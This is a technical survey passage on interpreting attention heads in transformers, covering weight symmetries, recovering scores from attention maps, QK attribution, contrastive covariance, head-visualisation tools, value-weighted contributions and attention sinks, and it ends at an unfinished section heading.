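Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, identify all the ways to change the weights of a single attention layer without changing the function it computes. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and their weights differ at most by the order of the heads, an invertible matrix applied to each head's queries and keys, and another applied to its value and output matrices. The theorem requires that all the weight matrices have full rank and that no two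 heads in a layer have the same QK matrix, which is true for almost all possible weights.

Rotary encoding permits far fewer choices of M. With the rotation R between the query and the key, the dot product becomes qᵀ Mᵀ R M⁻ᵀ k. This equals qᵀ R k for every query, key and distance only if M commutes with the rotations, meaning that they can be applied in either order with the same result. For example, exchanging the fastest- and slowest-rotating pairs of entries in both the query and the key would not change the dot product if there were no rotation. But with rotary encoding, the exchange would change the contribution of the previous section's query pair (3, 0) and key pair (1, 0) from −2.97 to 3.00 at a distance of three tokens.

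Tran and colleagues show that M can only rotate and rescale each pair. In a head with 64 entries, this reduces the number of free values in M from 4,096 to 64. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates a model's internal vectors to make them easier to compress, but it doesn't use the rotations that remain for queries and keys because there are too few to help. Yao and colleagues point out that M can still change the angles between queries, because it can stretch one pair more than another.

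This freedom also matters in trained networks. Tran and colleagues took six-layer models for images and text, gave the first attention layer new random weights and retrained only that layer. They repeated this several times and measured how much the loss rose on the straight line between two of the resulting sets of weights. After they matched the heads, 62 to 91 percent of the rise remained. When they also searched for the best invertible matrices within each pair of heads, 7 to 12 percent remained. Much of the apparent difference between the layers therefore came from different weights representing similar computations. These figures cover the value and output matrices as well as the queries and keys, so they don't isolate the effect of M on the queries and keys.

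### What one can recover from maps

None of this makes attention maps uninformative about the scores. Within a row, the logarithm of the ratio of two weights is exactly the difference between their scores:

log(w_ij / w_ik) = score(i, j) − score(i, k)

In the row for "slept", the weight on "cat" is about 20 times the weight on "the" (0.909 versus 0.045). The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, which matches the difference between the scores the noun-matching head gives the two words.

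Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, converts a whole map of attention weights into scores minus their row average. The method takes the logarithm of each weight and subtracts the average logarithm for its row. In the row for "slept", the result is −1, 2 and −1, whether the original scores were 0, 3 and 0 or 5, 8 and 5.

Converting weights back to score differences requires precise weights. If two scores differ by 20, the weights differ by a factor of about 485 million, and a heat map shows the smaller one as blank. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes that when attention is extremely concentrated, only the order of the scores matters, so a sharp heat map may show little more than which position scored highest.

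With enough different inputs, one can go further and recover the QK matrix. Franco and colleagues prove this for a single head as part of an argument about training. Suppose two QK matrices, A and B, give the same weights on every input. Their scores in any row can then differ only by a constant, and subtracting the score for the first position removes it. What remains is:

x_iᵀ (A − B)(x_j − x_1) = 0

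If the vectors x_i at the attending positions span the residual stream, and the differences x_j − x_1 do too, then A and B must be equal. The condition on the differences is necessary because any component that all positions share cancels in x_j − x_1, so no collection of maps can show how the head would respond to that component on the key side.

One map of a short sentence falls far short of these conditions. The map of the five-word capybara sentence contains ten independent score differences, while the QK matrix of a head in GPT-2 small has 94,208 independent numbers, even allowing for its rank of 64. A text of 1,000 tokens provides 499,500 differences, which would be enough if they were varied. But Lee found that, in 16 models with up to 7 billion parameters, 20 components accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the row-centred scores on texts of 256 tokens. The figure was still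 96 percent on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Most of the information in a long map therefore concerns the same few directions, and information about the others has to come from small differences or from other texts.

Inputs designed for the purpose are much more efficient. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives a procedure for a single head that attends in both directions, and it doesn't require access to the map. For the noun-matching head, which has three features, an analyst would first feed in each feature alone. With only one position, the attention weight must be 1, so the output shows directly what the head reads and writes for that feature. The analyst would then feed in four positions together, a vector of zeros and the three features, and use the single-feature outputs to solve for the weights that produced the combined outputs. This requires a value matrix of full rank, since otherwise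 different weights could give the same output. The zero vector always scores 0, so the log ratio of any other weight in the row to its weight is an actual score instead of a difference. In the row for "verb", the log ratio for "noun" is 3 and the other two are 0. The three rows for the features yield all nine entries of the QK matrix.

The parameters are harder to recover when a layer has several heads, because the layer adds their outputs together. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that the layer's outputs on chosen inputs still determine the parameters, up to the order of the heads, if the heads work in mutually orthogonal subspaces. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) requires only that the heads have different QK matrices and that none of them has an output of zero.

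These results have limited practical use for interpreting a language model. The procedures insert chosen vectors directly into an attention layer, and anyone who can do that in the middle of a model can usually read the layer's weights and compute the QK matrix in one step. But the results do show that maps from many inputs, together with the residual streams behind them, can determine how a head assigns its scores, even though a single map cannot. They determine only the QK matrix, not W_Q and W_K separately.

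### Competition among keys

Softmax divides by the total for the row, so each weight depends on every score in that row, although the ratio of two weights depends only on their two scores.

In "the dog and the cat slept", the noun-matching head gives "dog" and "cat" 0.455 each. Suppose a change to the key at "dog" lowered its score from 3 to 0. The weight on "cat" would rise to 0.801, although neither its key nor the query had changed. The weight on "and" would also rise, from 0.023 to 0.040, although "and" matches nothing. Someone comparing the two maps might look for the cause at "cat", when it was at "dog". The weight on "cat" would be about 20 times the weight on "and" in both maps, which shows that the difference between their scores had not changed.

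If the score of position k rises by a small amount δ, the weight on position j falls by about w_ij × w_ik × δ, so the effect is proportional to position k's own weight. If position j's own score rises by δ, its weight rises by about w_ij × (1 − w_ij) × δ. This increase is largest when the weight is 0.5. At 0.99, it is only about a twenty-fifth as large, so a head can come to match a position much better without any visible change in the map.

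In many heads, the first token is the main competitor for attention weight. Lee looked at one head in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on 256 tokens of Dickens. The first token's score was on average 6.1 above the mean of its row, which corresponds to about 450 times the weight of a position with the mean score. Anything that lowers the first token's score in such a row increases the weights on all the other positions by the same factor.

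Knowing which features produced one score is not enough to explain a weight. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their analysis, that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it didn't attend to the others. Their method lists the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but it can't automatically pick out the negative contributions that mattered, so a person has to search for them by hand.

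## Methods that read the queries and keys directly

Anyone who can run a model on their own hardware can record its queries and keys along with its attention maps. These vectors are hard to interpret because each is a list of 64 or 128 unlabelled numbers. Since 2023, researchers have tried plotting the vectors, splitting each attention score into contributions from named features, comparing keys that differ in a single property, and studying one head over a large body of text.

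### Plotting queries and keys together

The AttentionViz tool by Yeh and colleagues draws the queries and keys of one head as points in the same plot. For BERT and GPT-2 small, they used 200 sentences, which gave about 10,000 points per head. A projection method reduces each vector to two or three coordinates. The user can choose t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep neighbouring points close together, or PCA (principal component analysis), which keeps the directions in which the points vary most.

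Such a plot is useful only if queries lie near the keys they match. To achieve this, Yeh and colleagues make two adjustments that don't change any attention weights. They shift all the keys by the same vector, as described in the previous section. They also multiply every query by a number c and divide every key by c, which changes the distances between queries and keys but not their dot products. For each head, they choose the c that makes distance follow the dot product most closely, giving more importance to nearby pairs.

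They then measured how well distance predicts the dot product, using a rank correlation. A value of −1 would mean that the closer of two pairs always has the higher dot product. On the Wiki-Auto sentences, the average over heads was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, so distance predicts the dot product well in BERT and less well in GPT-2. These figures use the cosine distance between the vectors before projection, so they don't measure how much the projection distorts those distances.

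Heads that attend by position form recognisable shapes in the plots. The points of head 9 in layer 3 of BERT form a spiral, with positions running from the outside in, and maps of single sentences confirmed that each token attends to the next one. Heads whose points form many small clumps often attend even more strictly by position. Where queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens mostly attend to themselves or to other copies of the same token. The shapes stayed much the same across collections of text, so an analyst can scan all 144 heads at once and pick out the positional ones. In an image model, the plots showed one head sorting patches by brightness and another by hue.

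GPT-2's queries were shorter than its keys by 4.59 on average, while BERT's queries were longer than its keys by 0.41. The GPT-2 result puzzled every expert whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed. Such a difference in length could matter during training, but it needn't affect attention in the finished model, because the adjustment by c changes the relative lengths of queries and keys without changing any score.

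One of the experts admired the spirals but pointed out that t-SNE and UMAP distort distances, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Users can't tell from the plots, which display the vectors without testing whether a pattern affects the model. Another worried that displaying every head might be overwhelming. The tool also leaves out the values. Even a perfectly accurate plot would show only that a query and a key match, not which property they match on.

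### Splitting a score into feature pairs

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published QK attribution, a method for naming the properties that match between a query and a key. It starts from the residual stream because researchers can already label its contents using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

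Let f_a(x) be the strength of feature a in the vector x, and d_a the direction of that feature. The residual streams at the attending position i and the attended position j are then:

x_i = Σ_a f_a(x_i) d_a + b + e_i

x_j = Σ_c f_c(x_j) d_c + b + e_j

The vector b is a bias, which is the same at every position. The vectors e_i and e_j are errors, meaning whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Because the score is bilinear, one can put both sums into the dot product and multiply them out:

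q_i · k_j = Σ_a Σ_c f_a(x_i) f_c(x_j) (d_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_c) + terms containing b or e

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features. The part in brackets depends only on the head's weights and measures how well feature a in a query matches feature c in a key. The two strengths depend on the text. An absent feature has strength 0, so only features active at the two positions contribute feature-pair terms. The analyst sorts the remaining terms by size and reads the labels on the largest. If the list includes the terms with b and e, it adds up exactly to the dot product, and dividing by √d_head gives the score.

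In the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt from the previous section, this method separated two independent matches within one score. The table below illustrates the pattern with invented numbers for attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue".

| Query side | Key side: token after "Mary" | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle | Key side: any name |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Mary"** | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Name of an aunt or uncle** | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
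| **Bias** | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The entries add up to 4.5, and the softmax receives only that total. The bottom row represents a general preference for names, since the bias is present whatever the query. The other two rows show that this head needs more than one dimension. They have large entries on the diagonal and almost nothing beside them. If d_head were 1, each entry would be a number for its row times a number for its column, so every row would be a multiple of every other row, and this pattern couldn't arise. Kamath and colleagues therefore put the rank of the matching at 2 or more.

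A large model has far too many heads to examine them all like this. To choose which to examine, Kamath and colleagues trace how features at one position influence features at another in the next layer, and calculate each head's share of that influence. The share is the product of the attention weight, the strengths of the two features, and the degree to which the head's value and output matrices turn one feature into the other. They trained an autoencoder for every layer so that each step would pass through only one head, because the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features.

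One case was a French prompt meaning "the opposite of 'small' is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand" (large). Earlier work at Anthropic had shown that "small" features lead to "large" features in this prompt, but it could not explain why because it treated the attention weights as fixed. QK attribution identified a limited set of heads that carry this change, with "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When the researchers weakened the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" (small) or French synonyms such as "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

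Kamath and colleagues also asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", but answers "No" if the prompt has "red" instead. They found two sets of heads that attend from the colour word to "banana". In the concordance heads, "yellow" features on the query side and "banana" features on the key side raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" features lower it. In the discordance heads, the signs are reversed. The output of the concordance heads signals that the property is plausible, and the output of the discordance heads signals that the statement doesn't fit. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

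To test this, the researchers took the prompt with "yellow" and changed the query side of these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more to it. Even a moderate change flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". This is much stronger evidence than a list of large terms, because the researchers changed what the heads were matching without changing the prompt's words.

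In further tests, scaling the output of a single head of either kind was enough to flip the answer, and combining several heads made the effect stronger. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads required larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so more checks have to pass for a "Yes".

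The same heads also respond to arithmetic. Given "18+5=23?", the model answers "Yes", and the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5". The query-side features represent numbers spaced 5 apart. If the prompt has "6" instead of "5", the discordance heads attend more strongly. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model computed the sum first.

Part of this result doesn't depend on the autoencoder. An eigenvector of the QK matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales. When the query and key both contain that direction, a positive eigenvalue raises the attention score and a negative one lowers it. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. Concordance heads therefore generally respond to similarity between the query and key, and discordance heads to its absence.

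The errors are a more serious problem in other cases. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, QK attribution showed heads matching on a "correct answer" feature at the right option. The researchers then tried to trace how the model had recognised the correct answer, but the inputs from other positions were mostly in the part that the autoencoders could not reproduce. Rotary encoding also complicates the method by making the number in brackets change with the distance between positions for every pair of features.

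A term's size also doesn't reliably show its importance. In a model without rotary encoding, a query-side feature paired with the key-side bias adds roughly the same amount to every score in a row. Softmax cancels this shared amount, so the pair could be the largest term and still have almost no effect on the attention map. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates such terms by splitting each query and each key into an average part and a specific part, which divides the table of scores into four tables.

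The two tables that use the average key are constant along each row, so softmax cancels them. The third combines the average query with specific keys and shows which positions the head favours regardless of the query. The fourth contains the matches between specific queries and specific keys. Most pairs of features contributed little to it, and in one example a single pair was much stronger than all the others.

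### From feature pairs to rules

A complete account of one score still leaves out the competing scores in the same row. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) include some of this competition in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* by writing rules for a head's output. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and looked for the pairs of input features that activate each output feature. For instance, one output feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.

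Friedman and colleagues used an input autoencoder with 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million possible pairs. For each output feature, they took the 100 key-side features whose values raised it most, then the 100 query-side features that best matched each key-side feature. From these 10,000 candidates, they selected the most important pairs, either by the sizes of the weights or by how much a small change to each pair affected the output feature. Around 100 pairs were enough to describe most output features well. The descriptions were less accurate in higher layers and needed more pairs.

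Some rules require something to be absent. One output feature in the first layer normally responds to "com" at the end of a web address, after an earlier "://", but it stays off if the address contains "twitter". In the weights, the match between "com" and "twitter" is 0.097, compared with 0.079 between "com" and "://", so "twitter" takes attention away from "://". But the value of "twitter" doesn't help switch the output feature on, because it contributes −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://".

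Friedman and colleagues found such distractors for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. To test whether the distractors had an effect, they added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of texts that normally activate the feature. This weakened the feature on average, and more copies weakened it further. A list of texts that activate a feature would probably not reveal this effect, because it would leave out the texts in which the distractor suppresses the feature.

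The test of the rules was fairly easy because, for each output feature, they had to distinguish the texts with the highest activations from random texts in which the feature was off, and the two kinds of text are seldom similar. Each rule also uses only one feature on each side, so it can't represent a score that sums several matches, as in "Aunt Mary Sue".

### Comparing keys that differ in one property

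QK attribution and rule extraction are limited to features that an autoencoder has found. The contrastive covariance method of Lee and colleagues requires no autoencoder. The analyst chooses a property, such as the category of a word, and collects many queries from one head. For each query, the analyst selects a key k⁺ that matches it on that property and a key k⁻ that doesn't. The two keys should otherwise be alike.

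In a simple case, each query and key has only two entries. The first entry is the property of interest, 1 for an animal and −1 for a plant, and the second is 1 for singular and −1 for plural. A query is then (a, b), the matching key is (a, c) and the other key is (−a, c), where a, b and c are each 1 or −1 at random. Multiplying every entry of the query by every entry of a key gives a two-by-two grid, written q kᵀ:

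| | First key entry | Second key entry |
|---|---|---|
| **First query entry, matching key** | a × a = 1 | a × c |
| **Second query entry, matching key** | b × a | b × c |
| **First query entry, other key** | a × (−a) = −1 | a × c |
| **Second query entry, other key** | b × (−a) | b × c |

Over many examples, every product of two unrelated entries averages to 0. The grid for matching keys therefore becomes 1 in the upper left corner, the grid for the other keys becomes −1 there, and both become 0 everywhere else. Subtracting the second grid from the first leaves a single 2 in that corner, which means that only the interaction between the first entry of the query and the first entry of the key depends on the property.

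The general derivation takes the same steps. Let z₁ be the property of interest at the attending position and z₂ everything else there. The matrices B₁ and B₂ place these in the residual stream at that position, and A₁ and A₂ do the same at the attended position. The matching key has the same z₁ as the query, the other key has a different value z₁′, and both keys share a value z̃₂ for everything else. Leaving out noise, the vectors are:

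q = W_Q (B₁z₁ + B₂z₂)

k⁺ = W_K (A₁z₁ + A₂z̃₂)

k⁻ = W_K (A₁z₁′ + A₂z̃₂)

Subtracting the keys removes z̃₂ and leaves W_K A₁(z₁ − z₁′). If z₂ is independent of the property and averages to 0, it drops out of the average over all the queries as well. With E standing for that average, the difference of the two covariances is:

ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ] = W_Q B₁ E[z₁(z₁ − z₁′)ᵀ] A₁ᵀ W_Kᵀ

The subtraction leaves only the property of interest. It also removes any vector that all the keys share, whose effect softmax would cancel anyway.

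In a real head, ΔC is a 128-by-128 matrix. Singular value decomposition makes it readable by writing it as a sum of terms, ordered by strength, that each pair one query direction with one key direction. The directions are called singular vectors, and the strengths are called singular values. Lee and colleagues define the rank of the property as the number of terms needed to account for 99 percent of the sum of the squared singular values. The directions in those terms span a small subspace of the queries and another of the keys.

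They first tried the method on their artificial task, in which a head finds a position by two hidden properties. They had built the data, so they knew how many components each property had. The method recovered the right ranks as long as the two properties together had fewer components than the head had dimensions. When the head had to represent the properties in overlapping directions, the estimated ranks were wrong.

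To check the directions, they swapped parts of two keys, one at the position the head had attended to and one at a randomly chosen target. When they swapped only the parts in the subspaces for both properties, all the attention moved to the target. Swapping parts in random subspaces of the same size usually had a much smaller effect.

Lee and colleagues then wrote 2,000 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B that list items such as fruits, animals and vehicles and then ask for one category. They selected three heads that attend strongly to the items in that category. For each of five categories, ΔC had rank 1, so a single direction in the queries, paired with a single direction in the keys, was enough to represent "fruit" or "animal" in this contrast.

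Together, the five directions affect where the heads attend. In 1,000 new prompts, the researchers swapped the category part of a requested item's key with the category part of a key from another category. This moved far more attention, for example from the fruit to the animal, than the same swap in a random five-dimensional subspace. But some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads also use information outside the five directions.

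Lee and colleagues obtained a more detailed result from prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and then ask where one of them is. If the jam is in box Z and is the second object in the list, a head could find the box by using order, looking for the second pair, or by using lexical information (the identity of the object), looking for the pair with "jam". They isolated order by asking about the same object while varying its place in the list, and lexical information by comparing prompts about different objects. They did this for nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time.

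Order usually had rank 2 or 3, and lexical information rank 9 or 10. The prompts contained nine objects, but their number doesn't seem to explain the lexical rank, because the ranks levelled off when the researchers used more objects. Exchanging either the order part or the lexical part between two keys moved some of the attention to another box, and exchanging both moved most of it. These heads therefore combine the two kinds of information in a single score. An attention map on an ordinary prompt doesn't show them separately because both direct attention to the same box.

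Lee and colleagues also use the two subspaces to split up individual scores. They divide the query into the part in the order subspace, the part of the rest that lies in the lexical subspace, and a remainder. Because the score is linear in the query, each position's score is the sum of three contributions. In their example, lexical information contributed more than order did. Order also raised the score for box B somewhat, and lexical information did the same for box A, although both boxes were wrong. These mistakes are easy to miss after softmax.

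The method left part of the score unexplained. The division between order and lexical information is also somewhat arbitrary if the subspaces overlap, because the shared part counts towards whichever the analyst removes first. Lee and colleagues removed order first because its subspace is smaller.

The method's main limitation is that the analyst has to name the property in advance. It can show that a head represents fruit in one direction, but it can't find a property that nobody thought to contrast. It may also merge properties that the head represents separately, as happened in the artificial task.

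The invertible matrix M from the previous section creates a smaller problem for the singular vectors. It changes ΔC into M ΔC M⁻¹, which has the same exact rank but can have different singular values, so the number of terms needed to reach 99 percent can also change. In Llama, rotary encoding reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### One head across many texts

A head that matches aunts in one prompt may do something else in most other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool from Anthropic for studying one head over a large collection of text. The user starts with a scatter plot of all the heads in a model and picks one that is extreme on some measure. HeadVis then shows the texts in which that head attends most strongly and the words that most often send or receive its attention. It also plots the head's queries, keys and outputs with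 PCA and calculates QK attributions for any two positions.

Luger and colleagues use the PCA plots only to suggest hypotheses. The directions in which the vectors vary most do not necessarily affect the scores, and behaviours that look separate in two dimensions may not be separate for the head.

In one poem, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". On an attention map, this looks like a link between a word and a piece of formatting. QK attribution showed that the query-side feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line and the key-side feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was matching a rhyme.

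Another head in the same model was harder to understand. It attended mostly between the names of places, with some people and teams. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", although Kidd is better known as a Net. Luger and colleagues then wrote their own sentences, in which the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

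To test the pattern, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences, each stating that five named cities are all in a certain country. Four of the cities are in that country, and one is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. They call this same-set suppression.

They then looked for the cause in the queries and keys. They computed a query for each country and a key for each city from short standard phrases, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. The cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, so they tended to point in opposing directions. For cities in other countries, the average was +0.01, or almost at right angles. In the residual stream, before the head applies W_Q and W_K, a country and its own cities had an average cosine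 of +0.17, so these matrices change the similarity from positive to negative.

The exact size of this opposition, like other angles inside a head, depends on the particular weights, but the sign of the dot product does not. The opposition itself is therefore a property of what the head computes.

The foreign city gets the most attention because the other cities have low scores. Suppose the four cities in the country each score −2, the foreign city scores 0 and nothing else competes. The foreign city then gets a weight of 0.65, and each of the others gets 0.09. QK attribution for the foreign city alone would show almost no match, and the negative terms for the other four would explain its high weight. Luger and colleagues had so far studied only one pair of positions at a time, and they note that this would miss any rule that depends on competition between keys.

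Outside the constructed sentences, the head's behaviour was much less clear. Some of the texts with strong attention had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned several places in the same region with no odd one out. In at least one text, the head attended to a word because of a feature that an earlier head had written to it, so the word itself didn't explain the attention. Luger and colleagues conclude that same-set suppression is only part of what the head does with places. The 98 percent figure is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't measure how much of the head's ordinary behaviour the mechanism explains.

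Attributions for individual examples can also miss the limits of a pattern. One head joins the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the attributions suggested it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The public version of HeadVis runs on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, but it lacks the option to enter new sentences, which was essential to discovering same-set suppression.

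### Splitting the weights

A different approach looks for the parts of a score in the head's matrices. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write W_Q and W_K as sums of rank-1 pieces. They train the pieces so that a few are enough to reproduce the model's output on any one text, even when the method removes the most damaging combination of the others. Each score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query piece and a key piece.

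Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In several heads of one layer, a single pair of query and key pieces accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" in most sentences, but it usually affects the output only after words like "it" and "there". The researchers explain this by noting that a query piece contributes to a score only if an earlier position activates a matching key piece.

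It is not yet clear how well this works for the queries and keys of large models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's internal vectors, which let them apply the approach to Qwen3-8B. But their main tests on that model used the output matrix of an attention layer, not its query or key matrices.

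## Why a large attention weight can have a small effect

A head's queries and keys determine its attention weights, and each weight multiplies a vector. A position's contribution to the residual stream depends on both the weight and that vector.

### What each position contributes

A head averages its values, W_V x_j, and multiplies the average by the output matrix W_O. Both steps are linear, so multiplying each value by W_O before averaging gives the same result. The head's output at position i is therefore a sum with one term for each attended position:

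output_i = Σ_j w_ij W_O W_V x_j

The product W_O W_V is the OV matrix. Multiplying it by x_j gives the vector the head would output if all its attention were on position j. The attention weight scales this vector down without changing its direction.

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "the", whose transformed vector has a length of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on "cat", whose transformed vector has a length of 5. Then "the" contributes a vector of length 0.09, and "cat" contributes one of length 0.5. In the attention map, the line to "the" would be nine times as heavy as the line to "cat", although "cat" contributes more than five times as much.

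Like the QK matrix, the OV matrix has rank at most d_head, so in GPT-2 small at least 704 of the 768 dimensions at a position never reach the head's output. The contributions of two positions also cancel if their weights are equal and their transformed vectors are opposite, however long the vectors are.

### Measuring contributions in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each transformed vector after it is multiplied by its attention weight, instead of the weight alone. They applied this to BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia extracts. In an average head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths before weighting was 22 percent of their mean. In the most variable head, these lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two positions with the same weight could make contributions whose lengths differed thirteenfold.

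The correction was largest for the separator, a special token that BERT's input format places after each passage. Clark and colleagues had found that separators receive very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. They suspected that heads attend to separators when their usual function doesn't apply. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker that opens each input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Separators therefore contributed little despite their large weights, which supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion.

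BERT also tends to reduce the effect of common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors, which an attention map can't show. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also matched words with their translations more accurately using these lengths than using the weights.

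### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights if the text has at least two more tokens than each value vector has entries.

The proof compares the number of unknowns with the number of constraints. On a text of n tokens, each row of a BERT attention map has n weights. Each value vector has 64 entries, so the output fixes at most 64 independent combinations of the weights. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 fixes one more. On a text of 512 tokens, the weights can therefore change in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax weights are always greater than 0, so a small enough change keeps them all positive.

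In the smallest case, each value is a single number and the text has three tokens. The table shows three rows of weights that give the same output, followed by two corrected versions.

| | Value 1 | Value 0 | Value −1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Alternative weights** | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| **Alternative weights** | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
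| **Effective attention** | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Efficient attention** | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The position with value 0 can receive most of the attention or almost none. But a row that concentrates attention on one position can leave little room for the weights to change. If the original weights were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, no weight could change by more than 0.02. The proof also doesn't show that the head could produce the alternative weights. With its keys fixed, a BERT head can produce only the rows of weights that some 64-entry query would give.

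Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes the part of each row of attention weights that has no influence on the output. What remains is the row with the smallest Euclidean norm that gives the same output. On the texts from Clark and colleagues, this removed the peaks of attention to separators in BERT's middle layers and to punctuation in its last layers. But effective attention removes only what has exactly no effect. On texts of fewer than 64 tokens, it was identical to ordinary attention, so a large weight on a very short vector would remain.

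Effective attention can also include negative numbers, and its rows need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher argue in *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024) that this makes it unsuitable for explanations, because people can't easily interpret a mixture with negative shares. Their alternative, efficient attention, is the shortest list that gives the same output and sums to 1. Brunner and colleagues had already considered this version and found its interpretation unclear.

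Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but the three-token example contradicts this. Original weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.818, 0.333 and −0.152. As in the table, the position with value 0 receives a third of the total although it contributes nothing.

Naim and Asher experimented on text classifiers with a single attention layer. Replacing the weights with efficient attention left the predictions almost unchanged, as the algebra guarantees. When they started from one minus each original weight instead, the predictions changed considerably more. These results support the claim that, in these classifiers, the part of the weights that affects a layer's output also matters for the prediction. The experiments didn't include full transformers.

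### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but contributes little information. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, which received 57 percent of the attention in GPT-2 small.

Softmax makes a sink useful. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head can't give every position a weight of 0, even when no position is relevant. If it spread its attention evenly, it would add an average of irrelevant values to the residual stream. A sink prevents this by scoring fairly high for most queries and having a value close to 0.

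Suppose the first token has a score of 4 and a value of exactly 0, and there are two other words. If neither word matches the query, both score 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.965, and the head writes only 3.5 percent of the average of the other two transformed vectors. If one of the words scores 7, the first token's weight drops to 0.047, and that word gets 0.952. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses this as a gate:

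output_i = (1 − w_i1) × (output_i with the first token left out of the softmax)

A large weight on the first token therefore indicates that the head adds almost nothing at position i, not that the first token contains anything useful.

Removing the sink can still have a large effect, because softmax would redistribute its weight. In the example without a match, the weight on each of the two words would rise from 0.018 to 0.5, making the head's output 28 times as large. Xiao and colleagues, who named attention sinks in 2023, encountered this problem while trying to run models efficiently on long streams of text. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, the models worked with a sliding window of recent tokens until the first few tokens left the window, when perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens in memory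 solved the problem.

In real models, the sink's value is small but not 0. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied the Gemma 7B head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start of the text. Among the tokens in their example, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that, in a model with 124 million parameters, the value vector at the first position was 0.42 times the normal length.

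Some sinks may contain information. According to an analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that process both images and text contains structured, global information that affects what the model writes. An analyst therefore has to check the transformed vector before dismissing a heavily attended first token.

### How the first token becomes a sink

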